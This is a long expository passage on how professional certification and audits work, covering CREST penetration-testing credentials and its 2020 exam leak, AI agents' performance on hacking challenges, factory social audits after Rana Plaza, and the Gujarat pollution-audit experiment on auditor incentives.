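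### Certified people and accredited firms

CREST certifies people and accredits firms. A tester who passes a CREST exam keeps the certificate when changing jobs, whereas the accreditation stays with the firm. A client who sees the CREST name on a proposal needs to know which of the two it refers to.

CREST's latest scheme is for firms only. In July 2026, it added an optional module on the use of AI to its accreditation standard for penetration testing. Poireault (2026) reports in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that firms undergo an independent assessment of how responsibly they use AI, and that CREST can enforce the rules through its existing complaints and discipline process. By early September, CREST had accredited ten firms, which Poireault (2026) lists in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The module gives clients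 some assurance about a firm's governance, but it does not establish that the tester on their project can tell a real weakness from a false one reported by an AI system.

CHECK combines approval of firms with approval of individuals. A firm must have at least one qualified team leader, and only registered people may work on its CHECK tests. The Cyber Scheme, another exam provider, says a firm applying to join must also submit two recent test reports by a proposed team leader. These reports show how the person handled real clients, which an exam on a practice network cannot show.

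After a firm joins, the NCSC continues to check its work. The firm must submit its reports, except those on the most highly classified systems, and the NCSC reviews a random sample. This is more than most certifiers do, but a reviewer can spot muddled advice in a report and still not know what the testers missed. Finding that out would take a back-check, in which someone independent repeats part of the test. The NCSC also keeps its reviews confidential, so buyers cannot use them to compare firms. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) warns buyers that the NCSC has not assessed any firm's ability to analyse specialist technology, such as industrial control systems.

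### The CREST exam leak

In August 2020, someone posted files on GitHub, including a folder named "cheatsheets". Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* describes CREST multiple-choice questions with answers and step-by-step exam guidance. One file offered readers a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", with instructions to book it through their line manager.

Some of the documents carried the name of NCC Group, a large security firm in Manchester whose employees took the exams. NCC Group was a major backer of CREST, which set the exams, and one of the firm's directors, Mark Turner, chaired CREST's British arm.

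CREST replied that the exam material was old and did not affect current exams. NCC Group said the files were a mixture of its old training material and content that had nothing to do with the company. On 12 August, CREST told its members by email that it had retired the leaked parts of the exams. According to The Register's *CREST we are investigating NCC Group certification cheat sheet scandal* (2020), CREST described the retirement as part of a process that ran from June 2018 to July 2020. Some of the leaked material may therefore have been in use until shortly before the leak.

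A second batch of files then appeared on Dropbox. The Register's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020) reported that CREST had suspended its two Certified Tester exams, in infrastructure and web applications, for up to a month. CREST also appointed a former police officer to investigate. Turner stepped aside and the head of another security firm became interim chair, while the NCSC made its own inquiries.

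The investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence. In May 2021, CREST announced that it would not publish his report because it contained confidential information. *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), in The Register, says the decision angered many practitioners. *CREST / NCC Group* (2021), a nomination for the Pwnie Awards, a set of mocking prizes in the security industry, complained that CREST had collected evidence through a Gmail address.

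In June, CREST's president, Ian Glover, announced his retirement, which he said he had been planning for some time. Former NCC Group employees meanwhile told The Register that the firm used to show candidates marked copies of past papers. CREST's non-disclosure agreement barred anyone from sharing exam content beyond a small group of assessors, executives and permanent staff.

CREST published its conclusions in August 2021. Of the approximately 400 files posted, 25 contained material related to its exams. CREST found that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and non-disclosure agreements. One employee had discussed the exams improperly, and another person had written notes based on them. CREST held the firm "vicariously responsible" as their employer. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid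 cheating scandal* (2021) adds that nobody established who posted the files.

NCC Group kept its membership but had to accept new rules on security and training. In its reply, NCC Group (2021) accepted the rules and emphasised the findings that the breaches had not continued after 2014 and that there was no evidence that the firm had known about or condoned them, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

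The finding about unfair advantage is hard to assess from outside. CREST said it had seen no anomalies to suggest that candidates had benefited. But a firm that trains its staff well should have a high pass rate anyway, so the pass rate alone is weak evidence about cheating. A better check would be to compare the same candidates' results on exposed and new questions. The notes could also have stayed useful for at least four years, if people wrote them by 2014 and CREST began retiring the exam material only in 2018.

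Glover defended CREST's independence to Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*. He said that the investigator had no previous connection with CREST, NCC Group or the industry, and that all members pay the same subscription so that none has special influence. But equal subscriptions do not make members equally important, because a large firm sends more people to sit exams. The panel that considered the investigator's report consisted of CREST executives whom the member firms had elected. Firms that train their own candidates had reason to want a lenient precedent, while NCC Group's competitors might have welcomed a harsh one.

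None of this shows that NCC Group received favourable treatment. The investigator probably could not have persuaded 22 people to talk without promising confidentiality. But the promise left CREST asking the public to trust its executives' judgement about its own exams, based on evidence nobody else could see. Large accounting firms have also had exam scandals, but an outside regulator could fine them.

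### What leaked answers do to a certificate

Suppose 100 people take an exam and 30 of them are competent. If 90 percent of the competent candidates pass (27 people) and 20 percent of the other 70 pass (14 people), then 27 of the 41 people who pass, or about 66 percent, are competent.

If leaked answers raise the pass rate among incompetent candidates to 60 percent, 42 of them pass. Only 27 of the 69 certificate holders, or about 39 percent, are then competent, so an employer who hires a holder at random is more likely to get an incompetent tester.

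In general, if *c* is the share of candidates who are competent, *a* the pass rate among them and *b* the pass rate among everyone else, then the share of holders who are competent is *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*). The table gives this share for other cases, all with 30 percent of candidates competent.

| Case | Competent candidates who pass | Other candidates who pass | Holders who are competent |
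|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| Everyone sees leaked answers | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| One in ten of the incompetent candidates sees them | 90% | 24% | 62% |
| Everyone may try twice | 99% | 36% | 54% |
| No competent candidate fails | 100% | 20% | 68% |
| Half as many incompetent candidates pass | 90% | 10% | 79% |

A small leak is hard to detect. In an invented example with 300 candidates, the overall pass rate rises from 41 to about 44 percent if one in ten of the incompetent candidates sees the answers. Chance alone could easily cause a change of that size.

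Retakes are legitimate, but they do more damage than the small leak. The 54 percent figure is too pessimistic because it assumes that people who fail are as likely to pass the second time as the first, when some will have studied in between and become competent. Still, a second attempt helps incompetent candidates more, because most competent ones have already passed. The exam-only package in OffSec's *OSCP+ Standalone Exam* includes two attempts for $1,699.

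In the last two rows, halving the pass rate among incompetent candidates improves the certificate a great deal, while ensuring that every competent candidate passes barely improves it. A certifier who worries mainly about complaints from people who failed will tend to focus on the less useful change.

### Expiry and renewal

Even an honest pass loses value as technology changes. When OffSec revised its exam in November 2024, it added the scenario in which candidates start with a stolen employee account. People who passed earlier were not tested on that scenario, but their OSCP remains valid for life. An employer who sees only "OSCP" on an application cannot tell when the applicant passed.

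The OSCP+ lasts three years. Holders can renew it by retaking the exam or passing a more specialised one from OffSec. They can also renew without an exam by earning 120 continuing education credits and paying an annual fee. The credits show that someone has kept studying, which is weaker evidence of skill than breaking into a new set of machines. Holders who let the OSCP+ lapse keep the OSCP.

CHECK is stricter because an exam pass is no longer enough. In November 2024, the NCSC began requiring a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders needed a title at the "Principal" level or above by 31 March 2025, and team members needed one at the "Practitioner" level by 31 March 2026. Anyone who missed their deadline lost the right to work on CHECK tests until they obtained a title, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL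 and CTM qualifications*.

CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* explains that holders of the title must still pass a recognised technical exam every three years. They must also complete 75 hours of professional development over the same period, although the Council was still working out the details. A team leader who qualified in web applications must also qualify in infrastructure before leading an infrastructure test.

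When the NCSC introduced the titles, it treated its existing exams as covering most of the technical requirements and left non-technical skills to a separate assessment. In effect, a practical exam was necessary under Britain's largest official scheme but did not cover enough of the job. The title now works much like a licence for government work, though private clients can still hire anyone.

### When AI can pass the exam

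OffSec banned ChatGPT from its exams in early 2023, within months of the chatbot's release. It now bars chatbots and large language models from every exam, including the writing of the exam report, except in its most advanced exam, which covers exploit development. It argues that using a chatbot is like getting help from another person, and that typing in exam details discloses them to an outsider. Candidates may still read the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, so the rule restricts conversing with an AI system more than it restricts getting advice written by one.

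Working testers use AI routinely. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a CREST survey of 26 firms that do threat-led testing, in which testers imitate a particular kind of attacker. Of these firms, 81 percent had moved beyond experimenting with AI. The most common live use was in reporting and assessment, where OSCP+ candidates are not allowed to use it. Eleven firms in regulated testing answered a question about autonomy, and none of them let AI carry out tests by itself.

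AI systems have also become good at the kind of task in practical exams. In mid to late 2025, the security company Irregular gave three leading models ten websites with weaknesses based on real incidents. As in an OSCP+ exam, the models had to break in and retrieve a secret piece of text. An experienced human tester had confirmed that every challenge was solvable. The models solved nine of the ten, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*. Newer models have since replaced all three. In March 2026, an autonomous system from the company Tenzai ranked in the top 1 percent across several hacking competitions, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026).

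In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several AI systems look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines, a messier setting than a competition. Their own system, ARTEMIS, came second overall. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The AI systems were good at working through many machines at once, but they reported more false weaknesses than the professionals did and struggled with programs that require clicking on a screen.

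Capable AI systems are a worse problem for exam security than a leak, because they can answer questions that nobody has seen before. After the CREST leak, new questions could make the stolen answers useless, but new questions alone no longer protect an exam. In the worked example, covert help from AI would raise the pass rate among incompetent candidates just as leaked answers did. Certifiers therefore have to control the room and the computer, which favours test centres like those CREST uses over exams taken at home on candidates' own machines.

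Even if the exams were more secure, it would still be unclear what the certificate means. If a client can buy an AI system that breaks into standard machines cheaply, a tester's ability to do the same by hand is worth less. The tester's value then depends more on deciding what to test, keeping the tools within agreed limits and rejecting false findings. In CREST's survey, 92 percent of respondents thought a tester needs a client's explicit approval before sending the client's information to an outside AI service. An exam that bans such services cannot test whether candidates know when to ask for that approval.

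There is still a good case for banning AI from the exam. Someone who has never broken into a machine will find it hard to recognise when an AI system's account of an attack makes no sense. The ban also ensures that the result reflects the candidate's own work. But it would make sense to add a second part in which AI is allowed, and EC-Council has moved in this direction. Training Camp's *CEH v13 exam structure* says that the optional practical exam now includes tasks on the use of AI.

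A more demanding version could give candidates a practice network with flaws planted by the examiner, along with an AI system's report on it. The report would include both real and false findings and miss a few serious flaws. Candidates would have to confirm or reject each finding, look for what the system had overlooked, and explain to a fictional client which problems to fix first. The examiner could mark the candidates' findings against the list of planted flaws, but would still have to read their advice. Certifiers would need to rebuild the exam often, since the next AI system may make different mistakes.

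## How payment shapes factory and pollution audits

A practical exam can show that someone can find a fault, but not whether they will report one that the client doesn't want to hear about. Factory and pollution auditors have worked under this pressure from clients for decades.

### What a social audit is

Clothing, toy and electronics brands buy most of their goods from factories they do not own. From the 1980s, activists and journalists exposed abuses in these factories, and brands responded by writing codes of conduct for their suppliers and sending auditors to check compliance. These private inspections, called social audits, cover how a factory treats its workers, including wages, working hours, safety and child labour. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) cites an industry estimate that auditing firms earn more than $300 million a year from this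 work.

The brand usually decides whether a supplier needs an audit and which code applies. Either the brand or the factory then hires and pays an auditing firm. Human Rights Watch cites a study of one large supplier to 70 brands, which found that brands made the factory pay in nearly half of the cases. An audit cost between $645 and $3,700.

For that price, one or more auditors spend a day or a few days on site. The factory may know the exact date, only the period of the visit, or nothing in advance. The auditors walk through the building, read pay and time records, interview workers and discuss their findings with the managers. The auditing firm studied in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) gave its auditors a list of possible violations to mark as present or absent. The health and safety part had 28 items, including locked exits, missing first-aid supplies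 and eight items about toilets.

Managers often prepare for the visit too. Some keep a second set of books or coach workers on what to say, and consultants sell help with both. An auditor in Thailand and Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that coached workers deny doing any overtime, so it helps to ask instead whether they went to the pagoda on Sunday. Workers speak more freely outside the factory, but in a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands, only 10 percent said their audits included interviews away from the factory.

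The audit report goes to whoever paid for it and is rarely published. Some programmes also issue a certificate, valid for between six months and three years, usually after the factory has had time to correct its faults. This certificate is for the factory, whereas trial monitors and penetration testers are certified as individuals. It records that auditors found the site in compliance with a standard, but a buyer can't learn from it how long the auditors stayed, who chose them or whether they knew what to look for.

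### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

In 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Pakistan killed at least 250 workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019), the factory had received SA8000 certification three weeks earlier, after an inspection that the Italian company RINA oversaw. SA8000 is a standard for working conditions that the non-profit Social Accountability International maintains. Short and colleagues describe the locked exits and barred windows as clear violations of the standard, so checking for them was part of the auditors' job.

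The following year, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people who worked in its five garment factories. The German company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories for the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a programme that brands and retailers belong to. BSCI audits check factories against a code of conduct on working conditions and the environment, and are not structural surveys. Yet Clean Clothes Campaign reports that the audit described the building's "good construction quality". It also missed child labour, which any social audit should look for. Bureau Veritas, another large auditing firm, had audited a different factory in the building and overlooked several obvious building violations.

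Better training in labour standards might have helped at Ali Enterprises, if the auditors there did not know what makes an exit safe, but it would not have taught the auditors at Rana Plaza to judge whether the building could stand. They needed an engineer, or a rule against commenting on anything they were not qualified to assess. Clean Clothes Campaign recommends including engineers when an audit has to cover structural safety.

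Neither disaster shows that payment caused the clean audit report, because ignorance, haste, deception by managers and a wish to please the client can all produce one.

### The social auditors' association

The industry's main response was to make auditing more of a profession. In 2015, it founded the Association of Professional Social Compliance Auditors. Auditors take its exams and agree to its code of conduct, and auditing firms join as members.

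The association's credential became commercially valuable because of Sedex, an organisation through which companies share information about their suppliers. Sedex owns a widely used audit format called SMETA and allows only the association's auditors to carry out SMETA audits. No law requires the credential, but Sedex's rule makes it work rather like a licence.

Exams can screen out auditors who don't know the law or can't read a payroll. A code of conduct lets the association discipline an auditor who falsifies a report, if someone discovers it. Neither exams nor a code changes who selects the auditor, who pays, or how many days the fee covers. The association also has to judge the conduct of people who work for its member firms, as CREST did when exam material leaked from NCC Group.

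### Skill, time and pressure from clients

Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 current or former auditors between 2018 and 2022, most with more than ten years' experience. They generally knew how to find abuses but said they could not spend enough time looking or keep their findings in the report. Human Rights Watch argues that lack of skill was not the main problem.

One auditor inspected a factory in Myanmar for a Japanese brand and sent her supervisor a report with more than 20 findings. He returned it with nine because the brand wanted the factory to pass. She later resigned. Another auditor found a factory testing workers for pregnancy and was told to put this in an email and leave it out of the report. A third failed a factory for paying less than the minimum wage and hiding working hours, and the brand replaced his firm. He thought clients had retaliated this way in about a fifth of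 his cases.

In all three cases, the client was a brand, but several auditors said the pressure was worse when factories chose and paid for the audit. The owner of one auditing firm said suppliers call several firms to find out which are "flexible", then offer 50 or 100 more audits to one that is. Price competition also leads to less thorough audits, because a firm that wants three days for a proper inspection loses the contract to one that will do it in half a day.

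These anonymous accounts come from people who chose to talk to a campaigning organisation, so we can't use them to estimate how common the pressure is. They do show how a competent auditor can produce a bad report. The woman in Myanmar would presumably have passed an exam on labour standards, but that wouldn't have stopped her supervisor from deleting her findings.

Clean Clothes Campaign also blames cheap, quick audits and the interests of those who pay, but it is much more critical of the auditors' competence. It says many lack even basic training in workplace safety and do not understand workers' right to organise. One of its examples is Hansae, a garment factory in Vietnam that was audited more than 25 times in 2015, including by four large firms. A year later, the Worker Rights Consortium, a monitoring group, found wage theft, forced overtime and the dismissal of pregnant workers. A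 single poor auditor cannot explain the failure of so many audits by competing firms, but a gap in training common to the firms could, and so could their shared incentive to be lenient.

People who want to improve audits rather than replace them point to this kind of gap. ISEAL's *'Good intentions are not enough'* reports an analysis of three years of audits in Sedex's database. The audits recorded 235,000 breaches, but only 935 of them, or 0.4 percent, concerned problems specific to gender, and the most common of these were easy for auditors to detect. The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Can you improve social auditing to detect gender issues more effectively* describes a pilot in which auditors with extra training and a revised report format detected many more risks to women. The initiative favoured the method it was testing, but the result is plausible because auditors rarely record problems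 they have not been trained to look for.

The two views are compatible. Training affects what auditors notice, and payment affects what they have time to look for and what stays in the report. Clean Clothes Campaign itself proposes better training, a minimum price for audits, publication of every report and an end to conflicts of interest in how clients pay. It also wants contracts to let workers claim damages from the auditing company if they are harmed because an audit missed a relevant safety risk.

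### Which audits report more violations

Short and colleagues compared some of these influences using records from one of the world's largest social auditing companies. The records covered 16,795 audits, carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The researchers counted only violations that auditors everywhere interpret the same way, such as child labour, unpaid minimum wages and blocked exits. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 such violations per audit.

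Factories differ greatly, so the researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times. They also adjusted for the year, the size of the team and whether the factory had warning of the visit, among other things. The company said it assigned auditors by language and availability, with at least one qualified lead auditor on each team, which makes it less likely that the best auditors went to the worst factories.

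| Difference between audits | Effect on violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member has taken one more of the company's courses | 0.14 more |
| The team is all female instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The team is mixed instead of all male | Nearly 0.5 more |
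| A member has a graduate degree | No clear effect |
| More of the team has trained in a scheme such as SA8000 | No clear effect |

Experience also helped, but each year added less than the one before. The researchers suggest that new auditors learn tricks for detecting abuses, while veterans become more willing to let minor ones pass.

The results give some support to both sides of the argument. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, and the drop was about as large as the gain from four training courses. The useful courses taught specific skills, such as detecting payroll manipulation, and a graduate degree was no substitute for them. Training in SA8000 and similar schemes had no effect, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes certificates will fix audits. But that training covered a scheme's rules and procedures, and the data predate the association's exams, so the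 study did not test a demanding certificate for auditors.

The comparison between payers probably understates the harm from conflicts of interest, because both kinds of payer are clients, and Human Rights Watch's interviews show that buyers may also want a lenient report. The study included no audits in which a neutral body chose and paid the auditor.

It also had no independent record of what was wrong at each factory. A team that reports more violations may be more observant, or it may record trivial faults that another team would ignore. To tell these apart, someone has to check the auditors' work, as a group of economists did in India.

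### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditing firm visits the factory three times, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Until the reforms described here, the factory chose and paid the firm.

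The auditors already had credentials. The regulator certified each four-person team and renewed the certificate every two years. Team members needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. Only certified teams could do the audits, so the certificate was in effect a licence. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

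Nobody trusted the system, however. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them. Plants that reported a price paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking them all.

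Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things there:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
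- Engineers from independent colleges did back-checks, repeating a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of these plants, whose auditors did not expect the checks.

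Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, but back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 19 percent there. A reading just below the limit was convenient to invent because it showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

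Under the old system, 29 percent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reforms cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Their reports on plants in the reformed system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than their reports on other plants. The same firms, with the same credentials, reported different results depending on who chose, paid and checked them. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' readings directly with back-checks, but they had much less data for this. The result was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

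The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at comparison plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this gap, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the improvement, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because honest audits change behaviour when the regulator acts on them, and it was far more likely to act against the dirtiest plants. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when pollution was only slightly above it.

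The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The best clue is that reported pollution at plants in the reformed system, which had been falling during the first year, jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began. But the bonus started everywhere at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

The parts also arguably depend on one another. With higher pay but no back-checks, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business even with some back-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford to take the measurements.

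Back-checks work well for pollution audits because someone can measure the same chimney again ten days later. They would work less well for social audits, since a factory manager can unlock an exit for an hour or coach the same workers twice. AI systems are in some ways easier to back-check, because a developer can preserve the exact version that the first evaluator tested. A second evaluator would still need the same access, and the two could reasonably disagree about what a result means.

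### When honest reporting pays

We can summarise the auditor's choice in a simple condition. Let *F* be the future fees that an honest report would cost the auditor, *p* the chance that someone exposes a concealed fault, and *L* what the auditor loses if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money gains from honesty if

*p* × *L* > *F*.

Suppose an auditor expects $500,000 in future fees from a client that will leave after an unfavorable report. If a false report has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, the loss from exposure must exceed $10 million to deter the auditor, because 5 percent of $10 million is $500,000. Few auditors have that much to lose. A small firm would go bankrupt long before paying it, so raising the fine beyond what it can pay would not deter it any further.

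It is usually more practical to change the other two quantities.

| Fees at stake | Chance of exposure | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 5% | $10 million |
| $500,000 | 20% | $2.5 million |
| $50,000 | 5% | $1 million |
| $50,000 | 20% | $250,000 |

The reforms in Gujarat changed all three. Because auditors were randomly assigned and centrally paid, they could not lose a plant's business by reporting its pollution, so *F* fell close to zero, apart from any bribe. Back-checks raised *p*. The bonus meant that inaccurate auditors lost money even if the regulator never decertified anyone. The gap between the highest and lowest payments was only 17,500 rupees, or about $350 per audit, but a small loss could be enough to deter lying when auditors had so little to gain from it.

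Paying auditors more may achieve nothing by itself. Better pay gives them more to lose, but that only matters if someone might catch them cheating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Many auditors care about more than money. One auditor in India told Human Rights Watch that he had turned down about $1,210 from a factory that wanted a "special arrangement", and the woman in Myanmar gave up her job. But a system that relies on such people will tend to lose them, because clients hire more accommodating auditors instead.

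### A credential worth losing

A credential can help by adding to *L*, but only if it is valuable and its holder can lose it. Suppose the auditor in the example is self-employed and holds a certificate that raises her income by $150,000 a year. Over a 20-year career, the certificate is worth $3 million, ignoring interest.

If exposure always led to revocation, a 5 percent chance of exposure would mean an expected loss of $150,000, less than the $500,000 in fees. At 20 percent, the expected loss would be $600,000, and honesty would be more profitable. The chance of exposure has to be at least one in six for the risk of losing the certificate to deter dishonesty.

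If the certifier revokes the certificates of only a quarter of the people others expose, the expected loss at a 20 percent chance of exposure falls back to $150,000. If clients would hire her without the certificate, so that it adds only $100,000 to her lifetime income, the expected loss is $20,000 even if exposure always leads to revocation. However hard the exam, a certificate adds nothing to *L* if it never expires and nobody revokes it.

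Gujarat's old system shows how a credential can look strong and still fail. The credential was valuable because nobody could do the audits without it, and the rules allowed the regulator to take it away. But the regulator barely read the reports and nobody repeated the measurements, so *p* was close to zero and the threat of decertification had little force.

Part of a credential's value may come from the restricted entry and higher fees that Leland warned about. Those fees may be worth paying if they give auditors a reason to stay honest, but without back-checks and revocations, clients pay more and get nothing in return.

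Most auditors are employees, so the firm receives the fees while the individual holds the certificate. If a supervisor deletes an auditor's findings to keep a client, revoking the auditor's certificate would punish the wrong person. The penalty has to apply to both the firm and whoever approved the report. The social auditors' association has at least part of the structure for this, since it has both individual auditors and member firms.

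Companies could provide some of the missing information cheaply. Human Rights Watch (2022) wants companies that use social audits to disclose who appointed and paid the auditors, how much time the auditors had and whether they interviewed workers off site. If the audit reports were also published, unions and workers could compare an auditor's claims with what they see in the factory every day. This would make false claims more likely to be exposed, without anyone having to pay for a second audit.

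### From experiment to rule

Gujarat's regulator decided to make the main reforms permanent. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, and the changes took effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects a plant. The plants still pay, but at a fixed price. The economists belong to J-PAL, a research network, so it has an interest in describing the reform as a success. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could weaken later, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

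India has since adopted part of this approach nationally. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes new rules that combine certification and registration of auditors with a code of conduct and provisions for random assignment. The rules supplement inspections by the existing regulators. At the end of 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme and published a list of eligible bidders. In December 2026, India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* advised businesses on how to prepare.

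Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* says that the agency will certify and register auditors, monitor their performance and help with their training. Gujarat's old certificate lacked this monitoring. But the agency will also be judging people it helped train and chose to certify, and each expulsion will raise doubts about its decision to certify that auditor.

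## Who oversees the certifiers

India's new agency will find it awkward to expel people it once approved, as other certifiers do. The usual remedy is for a second organisation to oversee the certifier.

### The accreditation chain

TRECCERT, a private certifier, offers a certificate for people who audit AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to control its AI work. TRECCERT announced that ANAB, the American accreditation body, had accredited this certificate, which means that ANAB examines how TRECCERT assesses the auditors.

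Other accreditation bodies check ANAB through peer evaluation. Accreditation bodies that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, so a regulator in Brazil, for example, can accept a German certifier's certificate without investigating the certifier. Two international associations ran separate arrangements until 1 January 2026, when Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) replaced both. Regional groups still organise the peer evaluations.

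Accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers and evaluate one another, with no higher authority above them. Peers know the work well, but they have reason to be lenient with colleagues who may evaluate them next. Fees also create a conflict of interest, because candidates pay the certifier and the certifier pays the accreditation body. EU law reduces this problem by limiting each country to a single national accreditation body and forbidding these bodies to compete. In the United States, a certifier can choose among several accreditation bodies, so a strict body may lose customers to a more lenient one.

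### What the standard for certifiers requires

Accreditation bodies judge certifiers of people against ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard whose rules on training, examining and renewal came up earlier. The 2012 edition already required certifiers to separate training from examining, according to slides by IAS (2017), another American accreditation body. Under that edition, a certifier could not make its own course compulsory if candidates could learn the same things elsewhere.

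ISO (2025), a draft of the new edition, requires that whoever decides to award a certificate has not trained or examined the candidate. The certifier must not imply that taking a course makes certification easier, a rule that OffSec's old bonus points for coursework would have broken. It must also protect its questions, consider the risk of reusing them and look for signs of cheating in the results. These measures would have been useful to CREST before its exam leak.

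The draft is stricter about how a certifier designs a certificate than about what happens after the award. The certifier must do a job analysis and involve subject experts. It must also give a fair voice to everyone with a significant interest, such as employers and certified people, without letting any one group dominate. When setting the renewal period, it must consider how fast the technology changes and how much harm an incompetent person could do. Both would favour short periods for AI evaluators.

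The final edition appeared in March 2026. ISO (2026) lists three main changes: new and revised definitions, wording aligned with related standards, and rules for certifiers that use AI. Under the draft's version of these rules, experts must validate what the AI produces, people must oversee it, and candidates must be told when they interact with it. The certifier must also show that its use of AI is valid, reliable and fair. The definitions in ISO (2026) allow AI to supervise the exam.

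It is less clear how certifiers will prove all this. At a webinar described in ANAB's *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, someone asked how a certifier could comply if it used a commercial AI tool it had not helped build. The certifier could at least compare the tool's marking with human examiners' marking, but would have to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changed the model.

Certifiers have three years to meet the new edition. IAS (2026) will suspend the accreditation of any certifier that has not done so by 27 March 2029, and cancel it if the certifier still does not comply within six months. Accreditations under the 2012 edition can remain valid until that March deadline, 17 years after the edition was published.

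### What accreditation bodies do not check

Under the draft, an exam's validity is judged against its intended purpose, "as defined by the certification scheme". The scheme is the set of rules for one certificate, and the certifier may write it. An accreditation body can therefore find an exam valid without asking whether the skill it measures benefits anyone.

A certifier of graphologists, who infer personality from handwriting, could satisfy most of the standard even though graphology has done badly in controlled studies. It could do so by surveying graphologists about their work, inviting employers who use them to join its panel, writing an exam on the slant of letters, keeping the questions secret and making sure its examiners agreed with one another. The experts and employers it consulted would believe in graphology. An assessor might doubt it, but no rule would require the certifier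 to show that graphologists judge character better than anyone else.

In its introduction to the final edition, ISO says that certification schemes are based on market needs or demand, or on government requirements. It also says that other kinds of qualification sometimes suit a job better, but leaves that choice to others. This is reasonable, since an accreditation body that covers hundreds of occupations cannot settle the science behind each. But accreditation therefore could not have corrected the belief that clinical trial monitors should check every value, because that belief was part of the job as practitioners described it.

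TRECCERT is right to call its accreditation "a verified fact", but the accreditation covers less than a buyer may assume. ANAB has checked how TRECCERT develops and awards the certificate, not whether companies that pass these audits go on to have fewer AI accidents.

### A forensic certificate for $495

Accreditation also does nothing about certifiers that never apply for it. In 2012, Leah Bartos described in ProPublica how she became a Certified Forensic Consultant while studying journalism, with no background in forensic science. She paid $495 to the American College of Forensic Examiners, watched about 90 minutes of video and answered 100 multiple-choice questions online, using the college's study materials. Her passing result appeared on the website immediately.

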